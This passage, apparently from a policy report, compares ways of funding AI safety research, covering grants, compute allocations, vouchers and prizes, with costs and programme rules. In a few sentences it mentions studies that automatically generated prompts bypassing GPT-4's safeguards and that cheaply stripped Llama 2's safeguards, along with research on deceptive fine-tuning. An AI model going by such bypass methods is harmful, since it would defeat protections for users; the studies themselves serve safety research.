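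Extra projects don't necessarily bring lasting benefits. In a Manchester trial, small firms could win £4,000 towards work by a creative business, such as a designer or film-maker, if they added at least £1,000. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) found that winners were more innovative and had faster sales growth after six months, but that the difference had disappeared after a year.

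The Dutch result probably overstates what vouchers like Canada's would achieve. Few of the Dutch firms that lost the lottery went on to buy research from a public institute, whereas companies building AI products need compute with or without a voucher. A safety nonprofit that can't afford to rent chips is more like the Dutch firms, so a voucher could give it compute it would otherwise go without, provided someone else covers the co-payment.

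## Safety programmes that combine money and compute

A small nonprofit that wins a voucher or an AIRR award still has to find money for wages elsewhere. Some funders of safety research offer both cash and compute, either in one award or through a partner. The largest such programme is the Alignment Project, which gives cash grants with optional compute.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The other funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, philanthropists, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

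AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The funded projects were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Applicants to the Alignment Project had much worse odds than applicants to NAIRR, which had approved more than half of its requests. That fits the idea that money is scarcer than compute, but it is weak evidence because the Alignment Project's awards were probably worth several times a typical NAIRR award, and researchers anywhere in the world could apply.

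Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the 60 projects shared the full £27 million, the average would be £450,000 (about $600,000), enough to pay Geodesic's three researchers for almost 11 months. The average cash grant may have been smaller, because AISI first announced the £27 million as "available" and later described it as awarded, and because the total may include the value of donated compute.

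A grant can cover all of a project's eligible costs, so a nonprofit doesn't have to contribute matching funds, which most vouchers require. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes wages, travel, some overheads and access to computing resources among the eligible costs. Equipment that would mainly serve the team after the project ends doesn't qualify, so a grantee can rent GPUs but would have trouble justifying the purchase of a cluster.

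### Optional compute

Grantees can request compute on top of their cash. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the funders, supplies cloud computing, and AISI also has a compute budget with other providers. Teams can request dedicated hardware if their work needs it for safety or security reasons and the request is proportionate to the project. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also mentions API credits, so an evaluator who never needs a GPU could still use the compute support.

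AISI doesn't appear to have published a limit on this compute or the number of grantees who asked for it. That number would be useful to other funders. Most compute schemes offer only compute, but these applicants could request people, compute or both in the same budget, so their requests would be better evidence of what safety researchers lack than most of the surveys described earlier.

The projects AISI has described suggest that compute needs varied a lot. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to design rules for controlling AI systems, work that may require hardly any compute. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a method that should make training outcomes easier to predict, and they plan to test it "at meaningful scale", so they will need GPUs. A standard package of 10,000 GPU-hours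 might be useless to the economists and too small for the physicists.

The Alignment Project had about £15 million at launch and £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that its grant would allow AISI to fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted, without influencing the selection. If that account is right, money limited the round as a whole, because AISI had more good proposals than it could afford. At the average above, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects.

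Coefficient Giving's staff described the opposite problem: they had money available, but someone still had to find and check projects. The two accounts are compatible because AISI had already paid for the checking, and a funder with a list of vetted proposals can quickly use extra money to support more research.

### Applying to the Alignment Project

The first round was open to universities, nonprofits and companies in any country. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, so most doctoral students could not lead a project but could collaborate on one. AISI also invited unaffiliated researchers to apply and, unlike UKRI, said it would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the money. Companies could receive equity investment instead of a grant.

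The first application allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Each shortlisted team then worked with an AISI researcher for a few weeks on a full proposal. The researcher did not sit on the panel that assessed the proposal, but could keep advising the team after an award, typically through monthly calls. The programme therefore offered a little senior advice, which is scarce in the field, as well as money and compute.

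According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants who met the deadline of 10 September 2025 were due to hear between 5 and 19 November. AISI announced the winners on 20 February 2026, though it may have told them earlier. It preferred projects to start within two weeks of signing an agreement but would accept a later date if a team had to recruit, which UKRI's entry route to AIRR does not allow.

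The payment schedule is the hardest part for a small organisation. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. At Geodesic's planned wages, a team would need $55,000 for its first month before AISI paid it anything. A university can easily cover this, but a new nonprofit might need a loan or a donor. Cloud credits are presumably easier, because the grantee can use them without paying first.

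The government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. AISI has since closed applications and, without giving a reason, says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. For now, British safety teams that need more than an entry-level AIRR award have lost the most obvious place to apply.

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, had a similar design. AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits in any country, with extra funding or compute available case by case. AISI planned to decide on applications within about ten weeks. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition few compute voucher schemes impose.

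### The Center for AI Safety's free cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, offers safety researchers compute but not wages. CAIS says its cluster has 256 A100 GPUs, arranged in 32 nodes of eight on Oracle's cloud, and a team that helps people use it. Running continuously for a year, the cluster would provide about 2.2 million A100-hours, roughly equivalent to 750,000 H100-hours or 75 of UKRI's entry-level awards.

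CAIS lets approved projects use the cluster for one or two four-month periods with no limit on GPU-hours, after which they can apply for an extension. The project leader can add four collaborators at first. CAIS reviews progress three times a year, just after the submission deadlines of three large machine-learning conferences.

This arrangement avoids a common complaint about national supercomputers, that researchers have to predict how many hours they will use. But access to GPUs then depends on a queue, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many of them. CAIS warns that users may be unable to reserve any GPUs before conference deadlines.

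Jobs also stop after 48 hours unless CAIS agrees to a longer run. One of the 20,000-hour training runs by Tice and colleagues would occupy the entire cluster for about ten days, so the cluster is poorly suited to a full pre-training study. The fine-tuning experiment costed earlier would run easily on a single node.

CAIS restricts the cluster to work on the safety of machine learning. It excludes research that makes models more capable in general, even if that research would also make them safer. The rule prevents the cluster from subsidising ordinary AI development, but CAIS has to judge borderline projects. For example, a method that makes a model more reliable might count as either safety or capabilities research.

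CAIS lists 16 researchers as examples of its users, all of them professors at universities in the US, Britain, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea. It said on the application form that it had limited capacity and intended the cluster mainly for professors, though others could apply. Even so, some of the papers it has supported have authors from outside universities.

Some of those papers are well known. One showed how to automatically generate prompts that bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". A third, a broad assessment of the trustworthiness of GPT models, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

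The contribution of the free chips is harder to measure. One of the listed studies found that a few hundred dollars of computing was enough to remove most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model, cutting its refusals of harmful requests to below 1%. The researchers might have raised that sum elsewhere. CAIS doesn't appear to publish the number of users or the hours each project used, and a list of successes leaves out projects that produced nothing.

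### Schmidt Sciences' grants

In the latest description, from September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. As in the older American system, researchers need a grant before they can get computer time. CAIS therefore doesn't have to repeat a review that another funder has done. But the rule excludes researchers who have a salary but no compute, the people free compute would help most, unless they win one of these grants.

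Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies have little commercial reason to pay for basic safety research, because the benefits are spread widely and may take years to appear. Schmidt Sciences therefore supports academics and nonprofits. Its research agenda covers how models come to behave badly, how to measure and change that behaviour, and how to oversee systems that outperform people.

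Schmidt Sciences also argues that ambitious projects need a lot of compute, time and a mix of expertise. The 47 projects it features need very different amounts of compute. A study of how safety measures work at different scales of pre-training could use thousands of GPU-hours, while one on the formal verification of software might use very few. Access to a shared cluster suits this variety better than adding the same number of hours to every grant, as long as the queue is short.

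### Grants of a few hundred dollars

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes small grants and decides on them quickly. It reports making 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for compute and API credits to run evaluations, train small models or repeat published safety experiments. At $3.50 per H100-hour, the total would buy about 14,300 hours, less than one and a half times UKRI's entry-level award.

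Under its original rules, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered course participants $50 to $100 for a first experiment, then up to $500 if the results were promising. Participants paid upfront and claimed the money back, which is manageable for $100 but would exclude many people at $10,000. Those who spent nothing made no claim, so an unused grant took up only the time BlueDot spent assessing it.

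Most people spent less than 15 minutes on a BlueDot application, time that would cost about $26 at the pay rate in Geodesic's budget. BlueDot typically answered within five working days. Its applicants often needed less than a day on a few GPUs, so a two-week wait for a small NAIRR award would be a large part of a short project.

BlueDot did not pay for participants' time, so the grants worked only for people who had another income or were willing to work unpaid. It has since raised the limit to $10,000 and now also funds events and helping talented people into the field. It says some of its most valuable grants were for things other than compute. BlueDot has not published a measure of impact to support this, but the claim fits the evidence that people are often scarcer than chips. BlueDot still looks for a specific cost that is holding the work back.

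BlueDot can decide quickly partly because it draws applicants from its own community. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that carries out and funds safety research, had a $12 million grant to distribute but too few people to assess open applications. It therefore considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, according to its *Grantmaking*. A newcomer with a good idea but no contacts could apply more easily to a compute scheme than to a fund like this one.

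Training programmes can also supply small amounts of compute. CAIS gives some early-career researchers and people on training programmes access to a limited part of its cluster. This gives them practice on shared machines, which organisations told MATS they wanted new recruits to have. Anyone comparing safety fellowships should ask separately about the stipend and the compute budget, and whether the compute money covers API calls.

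Credits from AI companies can fill some of the gap between these small sums and a large grant. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 of credit on the company's Tinker service for safety research on open-weight models.

### Foresight's case against renting

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, wants researchers to own their computers. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* lists three risks of renting: suppliers may expose sensitive data, they may raise prices sharply, and researchers could lose all access if a cloud company or government decided to use the chips for something else. Foresight says five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

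Foresight's call typically offers $30,000 to $100,000 to people who develop local clusters. It does not offer researchers computing time. A successful project might produce a cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, or software to run such a cluster without expert help. Foresight favours applicants who will work in person at its Nodes, where it brings researchers together. It requires grantees to make their work open source and usually pays in one lump sum, which suits a small team better than AISI's payments in arrears. Applications closed on 31 October 2026, and the review takes about three months.

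Owning hardware takes a long time to pay off, though the worry about prices is reasonable after H100 rents rose by about a third in a year. The eight-A100 machine that Khandelwal and colleagues priced at just under $200,000 does roughly the work of 2.7 H100s, which would cost $9.30 an hour to rent at $3.50 each. The machine would have to run continuously for almost two and a half years to save any money, even ignoring electricity and repairs. If rents doubled, it would take about 15 months.

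Few small teams keep their chips that busy. Foresight suggests selling idle time to other users, which would help with the cost but bring back some of the security risk. Owning chips makes most sense for a team that has steady work and can't safely put its data or models on someone else's machine. A team worried mainly about prices could get similar protection from an allocation.

### The programmes compared

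| Programme | Money | Compute | Supplier | Who may apply | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (closed) | £50,000 to £1 million | Optional cloud computing and API credits | AWS and others | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country, with hosts for unaffiliated researchers | 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline, as planned |
| AISI Challenge Fund (2025) | £50,000 to £200,000 | Case by case | Not stated | Universities and nonprofits in any country | Up to about 10 weeks |
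| CAIS cluster | None | Shared use of 256 A100s, with no limit on hours | CAIS, on Oracle's cloud | New outside users need a Schmidt Sciences safety grant | Not stated |
| Schmidt Sciences | Grants of unstated size | Grantees can request access to the CAIS cluster | CAIS | Academic and nonprofit researchers | Not stated |
| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $10,000 | Whatever the grant buys | The grantee's choice | People in BlueDot's community | About 5 working days |
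| Foresight local compute (closed) | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 | A cluster that the grantee develops | The grantee | Individuals, teams and organisations | About 3 months after the deadline |

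## Choosing between compute, vouchers, grants and prizes

A funder with $100,000 for a safety team can give it either the money or GPU time worth the same amount. Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to give poor families cash or goods such as food and housing. The standard economic model of that choice implies that a small gift of compute is worth as much to a team as cash, while a large one is worth less.

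### When GPU time is as good as cash

Suppose a team plans to spend $30,000 of its $200,000 budget on compute and the rest on wages and other things. If it gets more money, it will keep spending 15% of the total on compute.

If a funder gives the team $20,000 in cash, the team has $220,000 and spends $33,000 of it on compute, which leaves $187,000 for everything else. If the funder gives $20,000 of GPU time instead, the team buys only another $13,000 of compute and still has $187,000 left, because the GPU time replaces compute that it would have bought.

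It matters whether a gift of $100,000 comes as cash or GPU time. A team with $300,000 in cash would spend $45,000 on compute. If it receives the gift as GPU time, it has more than twice as much compute as it would have chosen, and it can't use the surplus to pay wages.

| Gift | Compute the team uses | Money for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| $20,000 in cash | $33,000 | $187,000 |
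| $20,000 in GPU time | $33,000 | $187,000 |
| $100,000 in cash | $45,000 | $255,000 |
| $100,000 in GPU time | $100,000 | $200,000 |

GPU time is as good as cash up to the point where the gift equals the compute the team would have chosen if it had received cash. For a team that spends a share *s* of its budget *B* on compute, the largest such gift is:

- Largest gift as good as cash = *s* × *B* ÷ (1 − *s*)

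The first $35,300 or so of GPU time is worth its full price to the team, and each further dollar of it is worth less than a dollar. If the rest is worth 30 cents on the dollar on average, the funder could have helped the team as much with about $54,700 in cash as with the $100,000 gift of GPU time. A team that would have spent the whole $100,000 on compute loses nothing by receiving GPU time instead of cash, while a team with no more experiments to run gets no benefit from the surplus.

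In the model, the team can spend the money it saves on other things. In practice, it may not be able to if it has already signed a rental contract, or if its $30,000 came from a grant that pays only for compute.

It also assumes that people treat a gift of goods as money saved, but evidence from food benefits suggests they often don't. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) studied supermarket purchases by American households that received SNAP benefits, which pay only for food. Even households that already spent more on food than their benefits were worth did not treat the benefits like cash. Each $100 of benefits raised food spending by $50 to $60, compared with about $10 for $100 in cash (Brown University, 2018).

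If research teams behave the same way, a $20,000 gift of GPU time would raise a team's use of compute by $10,000 to $12,000, instead of the $3,000 in the table. Teams plan their budgets more formally than households do, so the effect may be smaller. But a grant with separate budget lines for wages and compute could also have this effect, because moving money between the lines takes effort.

Whether the extra compute is a good thing depends on whether the funder or the team has better judgement. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008), a review of the economics, describes paternalism as the traditional justification for giving goods instead of money. In one version, the people who pay care about what the recipients consume and don't want to leave the choice entirely to them. A safety funder may have a similar motive, since it wants particular kinds of research. But the team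 usually knows more about what its project lacks. The funder has the best case for overruling the team when their aims differ, for example when the funder wants a costly replication that would do little for the researchers' careers.

A voucher has some of the advantages of each. Suppose the team gets a 50% voucher for up to $100,000 of compute. The $30,000 of compute it had planned to buy now costs $15,000, and each further dollar's worth costs 50 cents. The team will probably buy more than it had planned, but it has no reason to buy compute it values at less than half the price. The co-payment therefore avoids the worst waste of a large gift of compute, though only a team with cash can afford it.

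### Why a funder might still give compute

The model uses market prices for GPU time, but a public funder may supply it for less. In the example, $100,000 of GPU time is better value than cash if it costs the funder less than $54,700, or $1.91 for an H100-hour that rents for $3.50. For the $20,000 gift, any discount makes GPU time better value than cash.

Owning machines may save less than half the cost of renting them. If the eight-A100 machine priced earlier ran without a break for five years, its owner would pay about 49% of the cost of renting the same computing power. Adding electricity, repairs and staff could easily push that above 55%. A government that buys thousands of newer chips at once may do better, so a funder should ask the operator for the full cost per hour.

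Unused capacity is a stronger reason to give compute. If a public computer would otherwise sit idle, an extra hour costs little more than the electricity. But this doesn't apply to the best-known machines. Every call for time on Isambard-AI attracted more demand than it could meet, and NAIRR apparently turned away good projects in its first round. When a machine is full, giving an hour to a safety team means losing whatever another project would have achieved with it. Smaller clusters with quiet periods are more promising, especially for jobs that can stop and restart.

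University overheads can be a reason to choose compute over a grant. Universities usually add a percentage to the direct costs of a grant to pay for buildings and administration. If the rate is 50%, a grant of $20,000 leaves about $13,300 for research. NSF told its grant holders in 2022 that cloud computing through its CloudBank service would not incur this charge, and San Diego State University tells its researchers the same.

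On those terms, the $20,000 gift of GPU time is worth 50% more than the cash. The $100,000 gift is still worth a little less than cash, at $54,700 compared with the $66,700 left from a cash grant after the university takes its overheads. A funder could get much the same result by giving cash but refusing to pay overheads on the part spent on compute. Compute also has less of an advantage at a nonprofit with low overheads.

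An allocation also protects the team from price rises. At $3.50 an hour, the team's $30,000 buys about 8,600 H100-hours. If rents rose by 35%, as they did between January and late October 2026, the same hours would cost $40,500, and the team would have to cut experiments or find $10,500 elsewhere. A government that already owns a machine is well placed to take this risk, because most of its costs don't change with the rental market. If rents fell, though, the team would do better with cash. A funder that gives cash can offer similar protection by holding back a reserve for price rises.

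Compute is harder to misuse than cash because nobody can spend an allocation on travel, which may reassure a funder that doesn't know the applicant. But the funder still can't fully control what its gift pays for. In the example, the $20,000 of GPU time lets the team spend $17,000 more on other things. Even if the team behaved like the households in the food study, $8,000 to $10,000 of the gift would in effect pay for other things. A cash funder can also guard against fraud by asking for receipts, as BlueDot did with its first small grants.

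Politics may matter more than any of these points. A government can present a supercomputer as national infrastructure that also serves medicine and industry, while grants to AI safety nonprofits have fewer obvious supporters. Companies may also prefer to donate credits, which can cost them much less than the list price. A team that would otherwise get nothing should accept $100,000 of GPU time, even if $60,000 in cash would have helped it more. But that is a poor reason for a funder to give compute if it is free to give cash instead.

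### What cash can do that compute can't

Free GPU time can release money for wages, but only up to the amount the team had planned to spend on compute. That is $30,000 in the example, and zero for a team with no compute budget. A cash grant of $100,000 would pay one researcher for about 24 weeks at the rate in Geodesic's budget. The same sum in GPU time would provide 28,600 H100-hours, but the team might have nobody to use them.

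Cash also pays for API calls, which many allocations exclude. Some public schemes have begun to cover them. NSF has awarded $20 million to expand CloudBank, which will then offer access to AI models as well as cloud computing.

Cash lets a team change its method when an early result surprises it, while time on one computer gives the team a reason to keep running experiments that suit that computer, even if interviews or a commercial model would answer the question better. The funder of a compute allocation also has to estimate in advance how much compute the team will need, and such estimates can be far off.

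DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave budgets to seven teams in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in other programs without human help. The contest was not about AI safety, but its spending records are unusually detailed. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models over about six days.

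| Team | Final score | Cloud computing used, out of $85,000 | Model credits used, out of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 211 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 154 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 136 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 10 | $7,100 | $600 |

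No team used all of its cloud computing budget or all of its model credits. Together, the teams used 46% of the computing and 23% of the credits. The organisers didn't want a lack of resources to limit what teams tried, and some teams used little because their systems crashed or had the wrong settings, so the low usage doesn't prove that the organisers forecast badly.

The winners' own forecast was also wrong. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that Team Atlanta set aside about $20,000 of its $50,000 in model credits for OpenAI's models and $8,000 for Google's, but used only $6,600 and $2,800. It came much closer on Anthropic's models, estimating $22,000 and using $20,000. A funder shouldn't expect an accurate forecast for a year when expert teams can't predict their needs for a single week.

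The seven teams left about $590,000 in credits unused. With cash, they could have spent the surplus on engineers, but credits also protected the funder because the teams couldn't spend them on anything else. NSF has tried to reduce the need to forecast compute use by letting grant holders request cloud credits when they need them, instead of budgeting for them in the original proposal.

Free credits may also have influenced the teams' methods. Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, but only one used them in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was costly and uncertain, while prompting the best commercial models was more predictable. Credits that paid only for commercial models presumably made prompting even more attractive. A safety funder that wants more research on open-weight models should therefore not give all its support as credits for closed models.

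### Prizes, and who can afford to enter

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to know in advance who will succeed. A prize works best when a test can score the results fairly, as in a contest to find flaws that the organisers have hidden in a program. It works badly for open-ended research, where nobody can write the test beforehand. The organiser also has to supply compute before the contest starts to entrants who can't afford it.

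AIxCC gave its teams a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues report that each team received $100,000 of cloud computing to develop its system, plus $50,000 of model credits from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each team also received separate budgets totaling $275,000 for three practice rounds and the final. The total was $525,000 a team, or about $3.7 million for the seven finalists, equal to about an eighth of the contest's $29.5 million in prizes.

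Anthropic normally limits how many tokens a customer can process each minute, and its standard limits were too low for teams working on several programs at once. The organisers also negotiated limits more than four times as high, which the teams might not have been able to get with money alone.

Richer teams still had some advantage, because teams could pay to exceed their model credits during development. The budgets for each round were fixed.

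Once every team had enough compute, engineering seems to have become the binding constraint. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems ran. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but stalled partway through, possibly because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of them worked on the winning system, so they had some reason to credit its engineering, but they also had access to the organisers' records and every finalist's code.

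Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this is weak evidence that extra credits would have helped, because a system that crashed stopped both spending and scoring. Theori scored 211 points with $31,800 of compute and credits, while All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain spent $75,400 and scored 154.

SafeBench, a Center for AI Safety (CAIS) competition for new ways to measure AI safety, was a more conventional prize. Schmidt Sciences sponsored it, and *CAIS Field Building* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The competition opened in March 2024 and CAIS planned to announce the winners in April 2025, so a team that started work at the opening had to cover its own costs for 13 months.

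SafeBench drew nearly 100 entries, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Its $250,000 prize fund came to about $2,500 an entry, enough to pay one researcher for three days at Geodesic's rate. Even a $50,000 prize would cover only 12 weeks of one researcher's pay. A team with no other income couldn't sensibly have relied on winning.

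Two of the top prizes went to teams backed by strong institutions. The company Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. They released it and presented it at NeurIPS before it won. Two Stanford research groups developed Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking skills, with guidance from three professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

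These prizes may have drawn attention to good work or encouraged the winners to do more, but they are poor evidence that a prize can get a new independent team started. CAIS runs its free cluster as a separate programme, and GPU time wouldn't have covered the cost of testing closed models anyway.

If CAIS had given $10,000 of compute or API credits to each of 100 teams, it would have spent $1 million, four times the prize fund. A funder could spend less by asking for short proposals or small prototypes first and supporting only the best ones. AIxCC cut its field from 42 teams to seven before the final rounds.

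Organisers can also pay for researchers' time before there are results. In Amazon's 2025 tournament on the security of AI coding tools, each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, and the winners got a further award (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This is a grant with a bonus for success, and it suits independent researchers much better than a prize alone.

### Matching the support to the constraint

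A funder that knows what a project lacks can use the table below to choose an instrument. If the last column lists a recommended addition, the result is a mixed award.

| What the project lacks | Main support | What to check or add |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of GPU-hours, with staff already in post | Allocation | Check that the code runs on the machine, and add some cash for storage and API calls |
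| A particular chip or supplier, when the team has some cash | Compute voucher | Check that the team can afford its share and doesn't have to pay the whole bill first |
| A few hundred GPU-hours | Small cash grant | Pay in advance |
| Researchers, engineers or supervisors | Cash grant | Add compute only if the new staff will need it |
| API calls | Cash grant | Use developers' credits as a supplement, since the developer can refuse or withdraw them |
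| Both people and compute | Cash grant with optional compute | Let the team exchange some of one for the other as its plans change |
| Permission to study a closed model | Help in negotiating with the developer | Add cash for wages, since GPU-hours can't replace permission |
| A known solution, when a test can score attempts | Prize | Give compute and some cash to a shortlist before the contest |
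| Something, but nobody knows what | Small cash grant for a pilot | Decide on further support once the team has records of what it used |

Three projects show how the choice works in practice. All of them use the prices and wage rate from earlier sections.

**An unaffiliated interpretability researcher** wants to do the eight-week project with sparse autoencoders. Compute and API calls would cost $2,900 and eight weeks of pay $33,600, so compute is a small part of the funding needed. A cash grant of about $36,500, paid in advance, would cover everything except a host's fee.

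An entry-level AIRR award would provide far more hours than the researcher needs but no pay. Cloud credits would also provide no pay, although Clemson University lists CloudBank awards of up to $10,000 a year at the lowest level, more than three times the cost of the compute. If the researcher already has an income, a $3,000 grant is enough and is probably quicker to get. A prize would be the worst choice, because the researcher would have to work unpaid for two months and might not win.

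A university group wants to run the full pre-training study, and the university already pays its researchers. The study needs 100,000 H100-hours, which would cost $350,000 to rent. With 50% overheads, a funder would have to give $525,000 in cash to cover the rental. The group should apply for a compute allocation, because it can use all the hours and would have spent the money on compute anyway.

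CloudBank's largest awards, at $75,000 a year, would buy only about 21,400 hours at $3.50 each. The middle level, up to $37,500, would just cover the $35,000 study of the last tenth of training. The group could do that study first and use its results to plan the larger one. If nobody in the group can run jobs on hundreds of chips, the funder should add about $55,000 to pay an engineer for three months, because a failed run at this scale could waste more than that.

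**A nonprofit evaluator** wants to test four commercial models on long agentic tasks. It expects to spend $25,000 on API calls and $109,000 on two researchers for three months, so it needs a cash grant of about $134,000. A compute allocation would help only if the evaluator also tested open-weight models, and a developer's usual credit would cover very little of the API bill.

Cash also makes the nonprofit less dependent on the companies whose models it tests. If the nonprofit plans to repeat the work on the newest models each year, the funder should agree to review the API budget annually, since the bill is likely to rise. The nonprofit could enter its finished test for a prize like SafeBench, but it would still need the grant to build the test first.

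## Setting the rules of an allocation and measuring its effect

A public body that allocates compute must decide who may apply, how to choose among applicants and what happens to unused hours. Small rules, such as UKRI's ban on Gmail addresses, can shut out independent safety researchers even when the body wants them to apply.

### Who may apply

The simplest eligibility rule is to require a university post. A university can sign the terms, answer for misconduct and often help with software. But the rule favours people who already have some compute. For the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts on public compute. *Computing Commons*, their report, found that academics remain the main users of many schemes and warns that a scheme can keep serving a small group who already know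 how to use public machines.

A more open rule would accept any organisation that can sign the terms. The programme would also keep a list of hosts willing to sign for unaffiliated people, much as AISI's Alignment Project offered to find hosts. An identity check could replace the institutional email address.

To see whether the rule works, the body can count how many people without university posts apply, win an allocation, and run jobs. If few apply, the problem is probably the eligibility rules or the publicity. If they apply but rarely win, the problem is more likely to be the selection criteria. If they win but never run a job, they probably need technical help.

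### A reserved share for safety

Safety researchers can compete with everyone else for compute hours or have a share reserved for them. EuroHPC uses a reserve for a different purpose, keeping half of its resources for researchers based in the EU and letting member states control the rest, according to Davies and Vipra.

A reserve would protect safety work from changes in political priorities, like those that removed the word "safety" from NAIRR's focus areas. It could also be small. Five per cent of the 8 million GPU-hours in Britain's 2026 open access call would be 400,000, enough for 40 entry-level awards or four full pre-training studies.

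There may be too few good proposals to fill the reserve, so unclaimed hours should go back to the open competition after each round. People may also relabel ordinary AI development as safety work. If reserved awards regularly go to proposals that would have scored badly in the open competition, the reserve is too large. Open competition has failed if safety proposals score well on method but keep losing on their fit with national priorities.

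### Choosing among the applicants

| Method | Main advantage | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Reviewers can reject a flawed method before it uses any hours | Decisions come after projects have changed, or the same groups win every round |
| First come, first served | It is fast and cheap while hours are plentiful | The hours run out within days, and most winners heard about the call early |
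| Lottery among sound proposals | Reviewers don't have to rank proposals they can't tell apart | Applicants submit several similar proposals to improve their odds |

The best way to assess proposals depends on the size of the award. Two reviewers who each spend half a day on a proposal cost about $840 at the pay rate in Geodesic's budget. That is 60% of the value of the 400 GPU-hours in the fine-tuning project costed earlier, but about 0.2% of the value of a 100,000 GPU-hour award. A scheme could approve the smallest requests automatically, as IndiaAI does, and save expert review for the largest.

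Expert reviewers can also approve a research theme without requiring a detailed plan. Gil and Jha report that AI researchers at NSF's 2024 workshop wanted this approach. A team might receive hours to study how fine-tuning makes models deceptive, then choose its experiments as results came in. This suits exploratory work but makes the team's estimate harder to check. Releasing the hours quarterly, with a short report before each release, would limit the loss if the work went badly.

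### Small awards that lead to larger ones

The workshop's participants expected everyone in AI research to need four to eight GPUs and many people to need 100 or more. A scheme can serve both groups by offering awards of increasing size. It might give 1,000 GPU-hours within a week of checking an applicant's identity, 10,000 after a short review, and 100,000 after experts have seen measurements from earlier runs.

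A system of increasingly large awards works only if teams can apply for the next one when they are ready. A British team that finished an entry-level award in late 2026 had no general route to a larger one, so its members might have moved to other work before one opened. The body allocating the compute should track how many teams finish a first award, how many apply for a second and how long they wait. It should also judge teams on what they learned, since rewarding heavy compute use encourages waste.

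### Engineers and unused hours

Many teams need help to use the computing hours they win. Davies and Vipra's interviewees reported a particular shortage of people who can connect large numbers of chips and make software run efficiently on them. Gil and Jha add that AI researchers want to change and update all their software, while national computing centres usually offer fixed settings that they upgrade slowly.

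*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) gives some evidence on the value of support staff. At five American research universities, differences in spending on support staff explained 39% of the variation in publications, compared with 15% for the capacity of the machines. Each extra $100,000 in support salaries was associated with about 135 more publications a year. If the salaries caused the whole increase, each extra paper would cost only about $740, which is implausibly low. Large, productive universities presumably employ more support staff, so we can't tell from these figures how many papers another engineer would add.

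A scheme can work out the value of an engineer from its own records. At Geodesic's rate, an engineer costs about $218,000 a year, which would buy about 62,000 H100-hours at $3.50 each. If the scheme awards a million hours a year, the engineer pays for themselves by preventing failed runs that would waste just over 6% of those hours.

To recover unused hours, the body could check each project halfway through and take back half of the remaining time if the team has used less than a quarter of its award without a good reason. The threat of losing hours may lead teams to run pointless jobs, which would show up as a jump in use just before the check. Teams would be less tempted to do this if they could return hours early, with a right to reclaim them later if the machine has room.

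The operator can also award more hours than the machine has. If teams use 70% of their awards on average, a machine with a million available hours could support about 1.4 million hours of awards. Long queues before conference deadlines would suggest that the operator had awarded too many.

### Reviewing projects for misuse

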